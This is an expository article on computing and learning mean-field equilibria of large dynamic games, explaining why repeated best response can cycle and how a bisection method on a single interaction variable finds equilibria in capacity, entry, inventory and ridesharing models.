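# Learning mean-field equilibria of large dynamic games with reinforcement learning when payoffs and transitions are unknown

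## Large dynamic games and the mean-field equilibrium

A dynamic game models several players who make decisions over many periods, where each decision affects the player's own future situation and the other players' payoffs. Economists use such games to study firms that build capacity, retailers that hold inventory and drivers who accept or refuse rides. With hundreds or thousands of players, the usual equilibrium becomes impossible to compute, so researchers often use the mean-field equilibrium (MFE), in which each player responds to the population as a whole rather than to individual rivals. One way to find an MFE by simulation is reinforcement learning, a family of methods that learn good decisions from observed payoffs without an explicit model.

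The usual kind of equilibrium is the Markov perfect equilibrium. Each player follows a rule that turns the current situations of all players into an action, and no player can gain by switching to a different rule. This rule becomes very large when there are many players. In an industry of 20 interchangeable firms, each at one of 40 levels of product quality, a firm needs to know only how many of its 19 rivals are at each level. But there are about 10^15 ways to spread 19 rivals over 40 levels, and the rule needs an entry for each. Weintraub, Benkard and Van Roy (2008), in *Markov Perfect Industry Dynamics with Many Firms*, estimate that storing it would take more than 20 million gigabytes of memory. Adlakha, Johari and Weintraub (2010), in *Equilibria of Dynamic Games with Many Players*, add that the rule is also implausible, because a firm becomes less likely to track the exact position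 of every competitor as the market grows.

Both difficulties go away if the share of firms at each quality level stays constant. In a large market the shares are nearly constant, because the good luck of some firms in any period roughly cancels the bad luck of others. A firm can then treat the shares as fixed and base its choice on its own level alone. In the example, the rule shrinks to 40 entries and stays that size if the industry grows to a thousand firms. The argument requires luck to be independent across firms. A recession that hits every firm at once does not average out, and the basic theory leaves out such common shocks.

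Adlakha and colleagues call mean-field equilibrium "stationary equilibrium", a term they take from the economist Hugo Hopenhayn. Weintraub and colleagues use "oblivious equilibrium" for a closely related concept with finitely many firms. "Mean field" comes from physics, where a particle in a large system responds to the average effect of all the others. *Computing and Learning Stationary Mean Field Equilibria with Low-Dimensional Interactions* (Light, 2026; first posted February 2025, revised September 2026) studies games in which one number or a few summarize the average effect of the other players.

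### One player's decision problem

Light assumes a continuum of identical players, so that no single player can move the population. Each player is in one of finitely many individual states x, such as a capacity or an inventory level. The population distribution s gives the share s(x) of players in each state. In the one-number case, s matters to a player only through the interaction variable m = M(s), which lies in an interval [a,b]. Three of Light's applications have this form:

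- Among firms that compete in capacity, m is average capacity, which determines the market price.
- Among competing retailers, m is average unmet demand, part of which moves on to other shops when one runs out of stock.
- On a ridesharing platform, m is the share of drivers who are available, and a higher share makes it less likely that any one of them receives a request.

Unmet demand depends on retailers' orders as well as their stock, so in that case Light applies M to the joint distribution of states and actions. In all three cases, a player faces the same problem in any two populations with the same m, even if the populations are otherwise quite different.

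For a given m, that problem is a Markov decision process, the standard model of a single decision-maker acting over time. In state x the player chooses an action a from a feasible set Γ(x), receives the payoff π(x,a,m), and moves to state y with probability P(y|x,a,m). In the capacity model, for instance, the action is an investment that succeeds with probability a/(1+a), and the firm independently loses a unit of capacity with probability δ. If δ = 0.51 and the firm invests a = 1, its capacity rises by one unit with probability 0.245, falls by one with probability 0.255, and otherwise stays the same. The interaction variable affects only payoffs in the capacity model, only transitions in the ridesharing model, and both in the inventory model.

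A policy σ(a|x) gives the probability of each action in each state, and a stationary policy is one that stays the same from period to period. The player weights a payoff t periods ahead by β^t, where the discount factor β lies between 0 and 1, and adds up. Write V_σ(x,m) for the expected total under policy σ, starting from state x. The value function V(x,m) is the highest total that any policy can reach, and it solves the Bellman equation

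V(x,m) = max over a in Γ(x) of { π(x,a,m) + β Σ_y P(y|x,a,m) V(y,m) }.

The expression in braces is the Q-function, Q(x,a,m), which is the value of taking action a now and acting optimally afterwards. A policy is a best response to m if, in every state, it puts probability only on actions with the highest Q-value. Anahtarci, Kariksiz and Saldi (2019), in *Learning in Discounted-cost and Average-cost Mean-field Games*, write the same equations with costs to minimise in place of payoffs. They define Q separately from V because the calculation in terms of Q carries over, through Q-learning, to a setting without a known model.

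All of this depends on m staying fixed. Garrido-Merchán (2026) points out in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that a player in a game faces an ordinary decision process exactly when the other players keep their behaviour steady, and not when they are learning at the same time. Holding m fixed while one player learns therefore gives that player an ordinary decision process.

The remaining piece is what happens to the population. If everyone uses policy σ while the interaction variable stays at m, each player's state follows a Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends only on the current one. The probability of moving from x to y is

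L(x,y) = Σ_a σ(a|x) P(y|x,a,m).

A distribution s is invariant for this chain if one more period leaves it unchanged, that is, if s(y) = Σ_x s(x) L(x,y) for every state y. Individual players still move between states, but the flow into each state equals the flow out of it.

### The two conditions of an equilibrium

A stationary policy σ and a population distribution s form an MFE if they satisfy two conditions:

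1. Optimality: σ is a best response to m = M(s), so that V_σ(x,M(s)) = V(x,M(s)) for every state x.
2. Consistency: s is an invariant distribution of the Markov chain that σ generates when m = M(s).

Neither is hard on its own. For a known model, the first is a textbook optimisation problem once m is given, and the second is a system of linear equations once the policy and m are given. An MFE is difficult to find because the policy has to be optimal against a population that the policy itself produces. Solving the two in turn, over and over, may never converge. With a single interaction variable, though, one can search for the right number m instead of the right distribution.

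In Light's definition, an ε-MFE keeps the consistency condition but relaxes the optimality condition to V_σ(x,M(s)) ≥ V(x,M(s)) − ε for every state, which limits how much payoff a player gives up. Here ε is measured in total discounted payoff, so a small loss repeated every period can add up to a sizeable ε when β is close to 1. Anahtarci and colleagues use the term only for a policy whose actions are within ε of those of an exact equilibrium.

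Real markets have finitely many firms, so an MFE is useful in practice only if its policy is still nearly optimal with finitely many players. Huang, Malhamé and Caines (2006), in *Large Population Stochastic Dynamic Games*, proved a result of this kind for continuous-time games with a fixed end date. If all n players use the mean-field policy and one switches to another rule based on its own state, that player lowers its cost by at most an amount of order 1/√n, plus a term for the gap between the actual mix of player types and its long-run proportions. Weintraub and colleagues let the deviating firm track the whole industry and showed, for oblivious equilibria, that its expected gain tends to zero as the market grows, provided that very large firms stay rare enough, which they call a light-tail condition. This gain is an average over the industry states that occur in the long run, so the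 policy may still be poor in a rare state far from the average. Adlakha and colleagues extended the result to stationary equilibrium, another name for the MFE, and derived the light tails from assumptions about payoffs and transitions, roughly that returns to size diminish. If one firm dominates, as Microsoft did in software, ignoring it is costly however many small firms there are.

The number of players needed for a good approximation varies widely. In the working-paper version of their article, Weintraub, Benkard and Van Roy (2005) found the approximation often useful with hundreds of firms and sometimes with tens. The published version mentions one example in which it worked even though the four largest firms held nearly the whole market, and another in which it failed until there were over a thousand firms. Theory suggests that the number depends partly on whether the population affects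 transitions. If it affects only payoffs, the players' paths are independent of one another and the proof is short, as in *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games* (2026). If it also affects transitions, a chance deviation in this period's population shifts the next one, and errors can build up. *Stationary Robust Mean-Field Games under Model Mismatches* (2026) studies a variant in which players guard against errors in their model. Assuming that the approximation error builds up at most linearly over time, it derives a bound proportional to 1/((1−β)²√N) for N players. *When is Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning Tractable and Relevant?* (2024) gives an upper bound for games of H periods that includes the factor L^H, where L measures how strongly the next population responds to the current one. If L exceeds 1 and the game is long, that bound may guarantee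 a good approximation only for unrealistically many players.

### What "unknown" covers

In the learning problem, the analyst does not know the payoff function π or the transition probabilities P, but has a simulator. The simulator takes a state x, an action a and a value of m, and returns a sampled payoff and a sampled next state. The payoff may be noisy, as long as its mean is π(x,a,m). Access to a simulator is a much weaker assumption than knowledge of the model, because a simulator can be a large program whose transition probabilities nobody could write down.

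The analyst is also assumed to know the possible states, the feasible actions, the discount factor, and the function M and its range [a,b]. Knowing M is trivial in the ridesharing model, where it means counting available drivers. The inventory model requires more knowledge, because Light's formula for unmet demand averages over the probability distribution of customers' baseline demand. An analyst who can evaluate M in that model therefore already knows part of what drives the transitions.

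The analyst must also be able to set m. If the analyst sets the share of available drivers to 40 per cent, the simulator has to hold it there for as long as the learning takes, whatever the simulated driver does. This is easy in software but usually impossible in a live market, where the share depends on what all the drivers do.

### The entry game

A game with two states illustrates the definitions. Each period a player either enters a market or stays out, and the player's next state is 1 after entering and 0 after staying out. The interaction variable is the share of players whose state is 1, so m = M(s) = s(1), with range [0,1]. Entering gives a payoff of 0.6 − m and staying out gives 0, so entering is better when fewer than 60 per cent of players are in the market.

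A player's state has no effect on payoffs or on the available actions, so the value function is the same in both states, and whatever the player does now, the future is worth βV. The two Q-values therefore differ only by the current payoff:

Q(x,enter,m) − Q(x,out,m) = 0.6 − m.

If m is below 0.6, the only best response is always to enter, so everyone enters and the share is 1, a contradiction. If m is above 0.6, nobody enters and the share is 0, again a contradiction. That leaves m = 0.6, where both actions have a payoff of zero and any randomization between them is a best response.

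Optimality alone does not determine how often players enter, so we also need the consistency condition. If everyone enters with probability p in both states, the invariant distribution has s(1) = p, which equals 0.6 only if p = 0.6. In the exact equilibrium, players therefore enter with probability 0.6, and 60 per cent of the population is in state 1 and 40 per cent in state 0. The equilibrium value of m is unique in this game, but more than one policy supports it. For example, players could enter with probability 0.8 after a period in the market and 0.3 after a period outside it. Each period, 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 of the population would leave and 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 would enter, so the shares in each state would stay the same.

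The game has an approximate equilibrium in which everyone instead enters with probability 0.59. The population is then consistent with m = 0.59, and entering gives a payoff of 0.01. A player who always enters gets that payoff every period, while one who follows the policy gets 0.59 × 0.01 on average, which is 0.0041 less. With β = 0.9, the discounted loss is 0.0041/(1 − 0.9) = 0.041, so this is an ε-MFE with ε = 0.041.

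The entry game also illustrates the finite-player error. If one player faces n rivals who each enter independently with probability 0.6 every period, the share m of rivals whose current state records an entry fluctuates around 0.6 with standard deviation √(0.24/n). A player who ignores these fluctuations earns zero on average, while one who first checks the rivals' states and enters only when m is below 0.6 earns about 0.195/√n per period, or roughly 0.02 with 100 rivals and 0.002 with 10,000.

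## Why repeated best response can cycle

The most direct way to look for an MFE is to follow the two equilibrium conditions in turn. Start from some population distribution, find a best response to it, let the population move for one period under that policy, and repeat with the new distribution. If σ_t is a best response to M(s_t), the next distribution is

s_{t+1}(y) = Σ_x s_t(x) Σ_a σ_t(a|x) P(y|x,a,M(s_t)).

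If the distributions converge and the best response varies continuously with them, the limit satisfies both conditions. An analyst without a model can run the same loop, using reinforcement learning to find σ_t and simulated transitions to estimate s_{t+1}. Light describes this loop as the standard way to compute an MFE, and he developed his own method because the loop often fails.

A variant of the loop lets the population settle completely between updates. Everyone uses the best response to a fixed value m of the interaction variable until the population distribution stops changing. The response function F(m) is the value of the interaction variable in this invariant distribution. It is well defined when the best response and the invariant distribution are unique. The loop becomes m_{t+1} = F(m_t), and an equilibrium is a value of m with F(m) = m. With one interaction variable, F is an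 ordinary function on an interval, and most of the loop's behavior follows from the slope of F.

### Two states and one action

Light gives an example with two states and a single action, so there is nothing to optimise. Let m be the share of players in state 2. Every period each player moves to state 1 with probability m and to state 2 with probability 1 − m, whatever its current state. If a share α of the population starts in state 1, then m = 1 − α, so the share in state 1 is 1 − α next period and α again the period after. A population that starts with 70 per cent in state 1 alternates between 70 and 30 per cent for ever, and the share stays constant only if it starts at the equilibrium, α = 1/2.

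The response function here is F(m) = 1 − m, which has a slope of −1, so the swings stay the same size. Since the players make no choices, the cycle comes entirely from how the population's movements depend on its distribution.

### The entry game with a logit response

In the entry game, repeated exact best responses make the share of players who enter alternate between 1 and 0.

A smoother response might seem to be enough. Entropy regularization adds a bonus to each period's payoff, equal to λ times the entropy of the player's action probabilities, which measures how evenly the player spreads its choices. The best response is then the logit rule, in which the probability of each action is proportional to exp(Q(x,a,m)/λ). In the entry game, where the two Q-values differ by 0.6 − m, this gives

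F(m) = 1/(1 + exp(−(0.6 − m)/λ)).

With λ = 0.1 and a starting point of m = 0.5, the loop goes to 0.73, 0.21, 0.98 and 0.02, then alternates between about 0.02 and 1. It does not converge to the equilibrium of the regularized game, m* ≈ 0.571, even though it starts only 0.07 away.

Near the equilibrium the error follows

m_{t+1} − m* ≈ F′(m*) (m_t − m*).

For the logit rule, F′(m) = −F(m)(1 − F(m))/λ. At the equilibrium this is −0.571 × 0.429/0.1, or about −2.4, so each round reverses the sign of the error and makes it about 2.4 times as large. The growth stops only because a share cannot leave the interval from 0 to 1. In general, the loop converges from nearby starting points if the slope at the equilibrium is between −1 and 1, and moves away if it is outside that range.

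More entrants make entry less attractive, so F is decreasing. Applying a decreasing function twice gives an increasing one, so every second value of m moves in one direction until it settles. With one interaction variable and a continuous, decreasing F, the loop m_{t+1} = F(m_t) therefore either converges or ends up alternating between two values.

Light finds the same pattern in the capacity game, where the market price is D − m for a demand parameter D and average capacity m. With D = 50, the equilibrium is 8.73, but the loop enters a cycle between 8.21 and 8.91 from each of the starting values 7, 10 and 12. With D = 45, it converges from a start at 7 to the equilibrium at 6.80. Average capacity affects a firm only through the price, so lowering D by 5 shifts the graph of F five units to the left without changing its shape. The graph is steep at prices around 41.3, where F falls by 0.47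 as m rises by 0.05, a slope of about −9.4. The loop behaves differently in the two cases because the equilibrium lies on this steep stretch when D = 50 and well away from it when D = 45. An economist therefore could not rely on the loop to find how the equilibrium changes between these two levels of demand.

### Smaller steps

An obvious remedy is to move only part of the way to the new value:

m_{t+1} = (1 − η) m_t + η F(m_t),

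with a step size η between 0 and 1. This is known as damping. The damped map has slope 1 − η(1 − F′(m*)) at the equilibrium, so for a decreasing F it converges from nearby only if η < 2/(1 − F′(m*)). In the two-state example every step below 1 works, and a step of 1/2 reaches the equilibrium in a single round. The entry game is less forgiving, as the table shows. Its last column gives the ε for which the regularized equilibrium is an ε-MFE of the original game, with β = 0.9.

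| λ | Equilibrium share m* | Slope of F at m* | Steps that converge | ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.550 | −0.99 | all | 0.23 |
| 0.1 | 0.571 | −2.4 | below 0.58 | 0.12 |
| 0.01 | 0.596 | −24 | below 0.08 | 0.016 |
| 0.0001 | 0.600 | −2,400 | below 0.0008 | 0.00016 |

The safe step depends on the slope of F at the equilibrium, which the learner does not know before finding the equilibrium. Choosing a tiny step as a precaution makes learning slow. Light sets λ = 0.0001 in most of his applications, only to make the best response continuous. With that value, a step of 0.0004 takes about 2,300 rounds to get from an empty market to the equilibrium, and every round requires a new best response.

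No fixed step works for all games either. Light points out that a change to the two-state example makes the cycle return. Let the probability of moving to state 2 be (1 + k)/2 − km, cut off at 0 and 1. The equilibrium is still 1/2, but the slope is now −k, and damping works only for steps below 2/(1 + k). A step of 0.1 therefore fails when k exceeds 19.

Steps that shrink over time do better. Suppose that F is continuous, the equilibrium is unique, and the step in round n is 1/(n + 1). F(m) is greater than m below the equilibrium and smaller than m above it, so every update moves m toward the equilibrium and can overshoot by at most the step size times the length of the interval. Since the steps shrink to zero but add up to infinity, m converges to the equilibrium, and the step sizes can be chosen without knowing the slope of F.

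The drawback is slow convergence. In the entry game with λ close to zero, m keeps overshooting 0.6 by up to roughly 1/n after n best responses, so reducing the error to 0.001 takes on the order of a thousand best responses. The argument also requires a single interaction variable, because with two or more the updates can circle the equilibrium instead of crossing it.

### Contraction

Most convergence proofs therefore assume more about the game. The most common assumption is that the loop is a contraction. For the response function this means that there is a number κ < 1 with

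|F(m) − F(m′)| ≤ κ |m − m′| for all m and m′.

Every round then multiplies the distance to the equilibrium by at most κ. With κ = 0.5, ten rounds make that distance at least a thousand times smaller. There can be only one equilibrium, because a round would have to bring two equilibria closer together while leaving both unchanged. The effect of earlier errors also shrinks with each round. If sampling adds an error of at most e per round, the distance to the equilibrium never exceeds the initial distance plus e/(1 − κ), and in the long run it is at most e/(1 − κ). This bound is the main reason the property is useful for reinforcement learning, where no round is exact.

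Xin Guo, Anran Hu, Renyuan Xu and Junzi Zhang (2019, 2023) are among those who use this approach to prove that learning methods converge. In *Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games with Strategic Complementarities* (2021), Lee, Rengarajan and colleagues object that the 2019 assumption is hard to check for a given game because it concerns the paths of the state and action distributions over time.

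Anahtarci and colleagues instead derive a condition from the payoffs and transitions themselves:

(3K/2)(1 + G/ρ) + K G Q_Lip/(ρ(1 − β)) < 1.

Here K limits how much the next-state probabilities change when the state, the action or the population changes. G does the same for the marginal cost of an action, and ρ measures how sharply costs rise on either side of the best action, so G/ρ limits how far the best action can shift. Q_Lip limits how much the Q-function varies across states and actions. A smoothly varying value function would be enough in an ordinary decision problem, but in a mean-field game the best action must also vary smoothly because it changes the population.

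The condition is very demanding. Its first term alone requires K < 2/3, and K has to hold for a change from any state to any other. The distance between two probability distributions is the sum of the absolute differences in their probabilities, which is 2 when the distributions have no outcome in common. In the capacity game, capacity moves by at most one level per period, so a firm with capacity 5 and a firm with capacity 30 cannot reach the same capacity next period. K is therefore at least 2, and the condition fails whatever the payoffs are. It also fails in any other game with many states in which players move only to neighbouring ones.

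Anahtarci and colleagues call the assumption restrictive. They note that averaged updates, such as Mann iteration, could compute the equilibrium of a known model under a weaker condition, but they need the contraction to prove that their learning algorithm converges. Letting the population settle between updates would not help, since that version has the same contraction coefficient and takes more work to estimate. The loop can still converge when the condition fails, as it does in the capacity game with D = 45.

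### Strong regularization

For games with finitely many states and actions, exact best responses practically rule out a contraction. Cui and Koeppl (2021) prove this for games with a fixed number of periods in *Approximately Solving Mean Field Games via Entropy-Regularized Deep Reinforcement Learning*. A rule that always picks a deterministic best response chooses from a finite list of policies, which lead to a finite list of population paths. As the population varies continuously, the rule's output must either stay constant or jump somewhere, and a map with a jump is not a contraction. In the entry game, the jump is at 0.6. In Cui and Koeppl's example, players go left or right and receive a penalty proportional to the number who went the same way. Unless the population starts out evenly split, repeated best response alternates between sending everyone left and sending everyone right.

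Entropy regularization removes the jump, and enough of it produces a contraction. If players receive a bonus for staying close to uniform randomization, Cui and Koeppl prove that the loop is a contraction when λ exceeds

n(n − 1) K_Q K_Ψ / 2

and a minimum level needed to keep the constants bounded. Here n is the number of actions, K_Q limits how strongly the Q-values react to the population, and K_Ψ limits how strongly the population reacts to the policy. For the left-right game the formula gives 1, and in their tests the loop already converged from 0.7 upwards. The entry game has a similar threshold: the logit slope is never steeper than 1/(4λ), so any λ above 0.25 gives a contraction.

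Regularization also changes the equilibrium. At λ = 0.25 the share of entrants is 0.55 instead of 0.6, and a player who follows the regularized policy gives up 0.23 in discounted payoff. Cui and Koeppl also prove that the regularized equilibrium becomes nearly optimal in the original game, but only as λ goes to zero, while convergence is guaranteed only when λ is large. Whether some value in between gives both depends on the game.

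Their experiments measure exploitability, the amount a single player could gain by switching to a best response. In the left-right game, rock-paper-scissors and an epidemic model, the lowest λ at which the loop converged gave lower exploitability than either the exact loop or uniform random play. At lower values of λ, the loop cycled. In a taxi problem too large for exact computation, the policy swung between two modes, and no λ gave both convergence and good play. Large values of λ push players towards random play, which had an exploitability of about 35 in that problem.

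One solution is to reward closeness to the most recent policy instead of uniform play, and to update that reference policy periodically. In the epidemic model, this lowered exploitability to 0.068, compared with 0.281 for the best fixed λ. But it adds an outer loop to an already slow computation, and Cui and Koeppl did not try it with deep reinforcement learning. Researchers continue to combine regularization with contraction arguments. *Entropy-Regularized Mean-Field Games with Average-Reward Criterion* (2026), for example, does so for players who care about their average payoff per period.

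### Fictitious play

In fictitious play, players best-respond to the average of past play, not just the latest round. If there is one interaction variable and the average is over past values of F, fictitious play is the damped loop with step 1/(n + 1). When players respond to a whole distribution, proving convergence requires further structure in the game.

The usual choice is Lasry–Lions monotonicity, named after the mathematicians Jean-Michel Lasry and Pierre-Louis Lions. If π(x,s) is the part of the payoff that depends on the state and the population, the condition is

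Σ_x [π(x,s) − π(x,s′)] [s(x) − s′(x)] ≤ 0 for all distributions s and s′.

The monotonicity condition roughly means that states become less rewarding as they become more crowded. Its strict form is commonly used to prove that the equilibrium is unique. In 2020, Sarah Perrin and colleagues used the condition to prove that fictitious play converges to the equilibrium. Such proofs usually also assume that the population does not affect transitions, which would exclude the ridesharing model.

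The capacity game satisfies the monotonicity inequality. A firm with capacity x earns x(D − m), so the sum in the inequality equals −(m − m′)², which is never positive. Repeated best response still cycles in this game when D = 50, so monotonicity alone does not guarantee convergence, and the averaging is needed too.

Potential games offer another route to convergence and allow several equilibria. In a potential game, the players' individual payoffs are the derivatives of a single function of the population. For the entry game this function is 0.6m − m²/2, whose derivative, 0.6 − m, is the payoff from entering. The function is 0 at m = 0, peaks at 0.18 when m = 0.6, and falls to 0.1 at m = 1. A full move from m = 1 to m = 0 therefore lowers it. Averaging works because it keeps the moves small, and a small move towards the best response always raises the function.

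In *Learning Controls in Mean Field Games*, Meynard (2026) uses this structure for continuous-time games with a fixed end date. The players average their actions rather than the distributions that result from them, and they may care about one another's actions as well as states. Meynard proves that this procedure converges to the set of equilibria, in a weak sense, even with shocks common to all players. The payoffs need not be monotone in the population, but each player's cost must be convex in the player's own state and action, and strongly convex in the action. Meynard could drop convexity in the state only in special cases, and does not give a rate of convergence.

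Outside these classes, fictitious play can fail. Cui and Koeppl tested a version that averages both policies and populations on three exactly solvable problems. It found the equilibrium only in the left-right game. A version that averages only policies also solved rock-paper-scissors but failed in the epidemic model. Combining fictitious play with regularization gave better results in the problems where averaging both had failed. With deep reinforcement learning, exact averaging requires storing the policies from all earlier rounds, which Cui and Koeppl considered too computationally demanding to try.

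### Strategic complementarities

In some games, players want to do more of something when others do more of it. For example, protecting one's own computer can be more worthwhile when other computers in the network are better protected. Adlakha and Johari (2010), in *Mean Field Equilibrium in Dynamic Games with Complementarities*, study dynamic games with this property and give recommender systems and the search for trading partners as further examples. Formally, a higher population distribution must increase the gain from being in a higher state, and transitions must satisfy similar conditions.

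Suppose there is one interaction variable and F is increasing. If the first round raises m, then F(m) rises too, so the second round raises m again, and so on. The values climb until they reach an equilibrium, however steep F is. Adlakha and Johari extend this idea to whole distributions, ordered by how much weight each puts on high states. If all players start in the lowest state, the loop converges to the lowest equilibrium among those in which players in higher states take higher actions. If they all start in the highest state, it converges to the highest such equilibrium.

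They prove convergence for the version that waits for the population to settle and for a version in which players treat the current distribution as permanent and act on it for one period. They think the one-period version describes real behaviour better, because players are unlikely to calculate where their competitors' distribution will end up.

The guarantee does not include a unique equilibrium or a rate of convergence. Lee and colleagues prove convergence for a variant in which players choose each non-preferred action with a small fixed probability. They note that the number of rounds is hard to bound because the proof relies on monotone movement rather than contraction. Their theorem allows any initial distribution, but the proof starts from the smallest one.

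When the model is unknown and must be learned from samples, the lack of a contraction can greatly increase the number of samples required. In the bound that Lee and colleagues derive, errors can multiply from round to round. If each round can double an error, twenty rounds can make it about a million times larger, and the required number of samples grows at least with the square of that factor. If a contraction is assumed, the factor no longer depends on the number of rounds.

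Even so, the bound requires a small change in the Q-function to cause only a small change in the transition probabilities under the resulting policy. This condition is hard to meet when players put most of their probability on a single action, because a tiny change in two nearly equal Q-values can switch the preferred action and shift the probabilities abruptly.

Complementarity also fails in much ordinary competition. When rivals build more capacity, the price falls and a firm gains less from expanding. Similarly, a firm gains less from entering a market when more rivals enter. In both games F is decreasing, so repeated best response alternates as described above instead of moving steadily towards an equilibrium.

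## Finding the equilibrium by bisection when the model is known

Repeated best response takes F(m) as its next guess, so whether it converges depends on how steep F is near the equilibrium. Light uses F(m) only to find out whether the current guess is too low or too high. He works with the residual

f(m) = m − F(m),

where F is the response function. If the residual is negative, the population's response is larger than the guess, and if it is positive, the response is smaller. An equilibrium is a root of f, which means a value of m with f(m) = 0. An analyst who knows the payoffs and transition probabilities can calculate f(m) for any m, so the task is to find a root of a function of one variable.

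### The algorithm

Bisection is one of the simplest ways to find a root of a continuous function, and Pieroni's doctoral lecture notes, *Heterogeneous Agents Models*, open with it. If the function is negative at one end of an interval and positive at the other, it must be zero somewhere in between. The sign at the midpoint shows which half is certain to contain a root, and the search continues in that half.

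Light's Algorithm 1 starts with the interval [a,b], which contains every possible value of M, and repeats four steps:

1. Set m to the midpoint, (a + b)/2.
2. Solve one player's decision problem with the interaction variable fixed at m. This gives a best response σ.
3. Compute the invariant distribution s of the Markov chain that σ generates at m.
4. Compute f(m) = m − M(s). If it is positive, m becomes the new b. If it is negative, m becomes the new a. If it is zero, stop.

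Step 2 uses value iteration. The analyst starts with any guess for the value function, puts it into the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, and repeats the calculation with the result. Each pass multiplies the largest possible error by β. With β = 0.95, about 135 passes make the error a thousand times smaller.

Step 3 is a system of linear equations, with 40 unknown shares if the capacity game has 40 capacity levels. The equations are linear only because m stays fixed. In the full equilibrium problem, the transition probabilities L(x,y) change with s, both directly and through the policy.

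If the population contains several permanent types of player, the analyst carries out steps 2 and 3 for each type and combines the distributions according to the types' shares.

For example, in the entry game with entropy regularization at λ = 0.1, everyone uses the logit rule, so F(m) = 1/(1 + exp(−(0.6 − m)/0.1)).

| Round | Interval | Midpoint m | F(m) | f(m) | Half kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
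| 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.731 | −0.231 | upper |
| 2 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.75 | 0.182 | 0.568 | lower |
| 3 | 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.438 | 0.187 | lower |
| 4 | 0.5 to 0.625 | 0.5625 | 0.593 | −0.030 | upper |
| 5 | 0.5625 to 0.625 | 0.594 | 0.516 | 0.078 | lower |
| 6 | 0.5625 to 0.594 | 0.578 | 0.554 | 0.024 | lower |
| 7 | 0.5625 to 0.578 | 0.570 | 0.574 | −0.003 | upper |

The root is about 0.5713, which repeated best response fails to reach from the same starting point. Each round of bisection halves the interval and keeps the root inside it, although the midpoint does not always get closer to the root. The fifth midpoint, for example, is further away than the fourth.

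### Why the search converges

The signs at the two ends are known before any calculation. F(m) is a value of M, so it lies between a and b. Hence F(a) ≥ a and F(b) ≤ b, which means that

f(a) ≤ 0 ≤ f(b).

Step 4 preserves this pattern, because a midpoint replaces the left end only if f is negative there and the right end only if f is positive there. If f is continuous, every interval that the search keeps contains a root. The intervals are nested and their lengths shrink to zero, so their left and right ends converge to a single point m*. Since f is at most zero at every left end and at least zero at every right end, f(m*) = 0 by continuity. The best response to m* and its invariant distribution then satisfy both conditions of an equilibrium.

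Bisection relies on f being continuous. Light proves continuity by tracing the effect of a small change in m on the player's values, then on the policy, the population and finally the function M.

The values come first. Payoffs and transition probabilities vary continuously with m by assumption. Let T_m stand for one pass of value iteration at m, applied to a Q-function, and let ‖·‖ be the largest absolute difference over all states and actions. Since T_m brings any two Q-functions closer by a factor of β, the correct Q-functions at m and m′ satisfy

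‖Q_m − Q_m′‖ ≤ ‖T_m Q_m′ − T_m′ Q_m′‖ / (1 − β).

The right-hand side compares two updates of the same function, one using the payoffs and transitions at m and the other using those at m′. It goes to zero as m′ approaches m, and so does the difference between the Q-functions.

If the policy varies continuously with the Q-values, the transition matrix L varies continuously with m. Take a sequence m_k that converges to m, and an invariant distribution for each m_k. Because there are finitely many states, a subsequence of these distributions converges, and its limit is invariant under the transition matrix at m. If that matrix has only one invariant distribution, every convergent subsequence has the same limit, so the whole sequence converges to it. M is continuous by assumption, which completes the proof.

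Light ensures a unique invariant distribution by assuming that the Markov chain is ergodic, meaning that a player can eventually get from any state to any other and isn't limited to returning to a state at fixed intervals. Without this assumption, F can jump even when the transition probabilities are continuous in the population distribution. Suppose there are two states and one action, and m is the share of players in state 2. Players leave state 1 with probability 0.5 − m if m is below 0.5, and leave state 2 with probability m − 0.5 if m is above 0.5. Otherwise they stay where they are. For any m below 0.5, everyone ends up in state 2, so F(m) = 1. For any m above 0.5, everyone ends up in state 1, so F(m) = 0. At m = 0.5 nobody moves, so every distribution is invariant.

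Keeping the transition probabilities continuous in m can also require care in building the model. In Light's inventory game, a retailer faces its own baseline demand plus a share of its rivals' average unmet demand, and this total may not be a whole number. Rounding to the nearest unit would make the transition probabilities jump at certain values of m, so Light rounds at random. A demand of 3.4, for example, becomes 3 with probability 0.6 and 4 with probability 0.4. His social learning model, in which players form beliefs from private signals and the average belief of others, can round to the nearest grid point because normally distributed noise in the signals already makes the probabilities change smoothly.

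This proof does not limit the slope of F. The only contraction it uses is in a single player's decision problem, which holds in every game with β below 1. The whole loop need not be a contraction, and F need not be monotone. If F(m) = m has several solutions, bisection converges to one of them.

The speed does not depend on the slope of F either. The midpoint in round n lies within (b − a)/2^n of a root. In the entry game, ten rounds bring m within 0.001 of the equilibrium, while averaging with shrinking steps takes on the order of a thousand. Bisection uses only signs, so a steep F does not cause overshooting.

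### Ties between actions

The proof can fail at the step from values to policy. In the version Light posted in February 2025, the theorem assumes exactly one optimal policy for each m. The policy is then continuous by a standard result about maximisation. This assumption is much stronger than it looks when players choose from a finite list of actions.

In the entry game without regularization, F(m) is 1 below 0.6 and 0 above it, so the residual is

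f(m) = m − 1 for m < 0.6, and f(m) = m for m > 0.6.

The function f jumps from −0.4 to 0.6 without passing through zero. At an input of exactly 0.6, the two actions tie. A program that breaks the tie by choosing one of them gets F(0.6) = 0 or F(0.6) = 1, so f has no root.

Bisection still converges to the equilibrium value m = 0.6, since the residual has the right sign on both sides. But the residual's absolute value never falls below 0.4, so a program that stops only when the residual is small would run forever. Bisection also fails to find a policy that supports this equilibrium. If everyone follows the policy found just below 0.6, everyone enters and each player loses 0.4 per period. With β = 0.9, a player could then gain 4 in discounted payoff by staying out for good.

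The same problem arises in every game with finitely many actions in which the best action depends on m. Suppose that in some state action A is the only best action at one value of m, but is no longer a best action at a higher value. As m increases from the first value, there is a last point up to which A remains a best action. Just beyond this point, some other action B has a higher Q-value than A. Because Q-values are continuous in m, A and B must be equally good at the point itself, so the best action is not unique there. Therefore, if the best action is unique for every m in the interval, it must be the same action throughout.

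With finitely many actions, the theorem of February 2025 thus covers only games in which players never change their behaviour in response to m. The population can still influence itself through the transition probabilities, as in the two-state example with F(m) = 1 − m. But a ridesharing model would be of little interest if drivers accepted the same requests regardless of how many other drivers were available. The theorem is less restrictive for games in which actions vary continuously.

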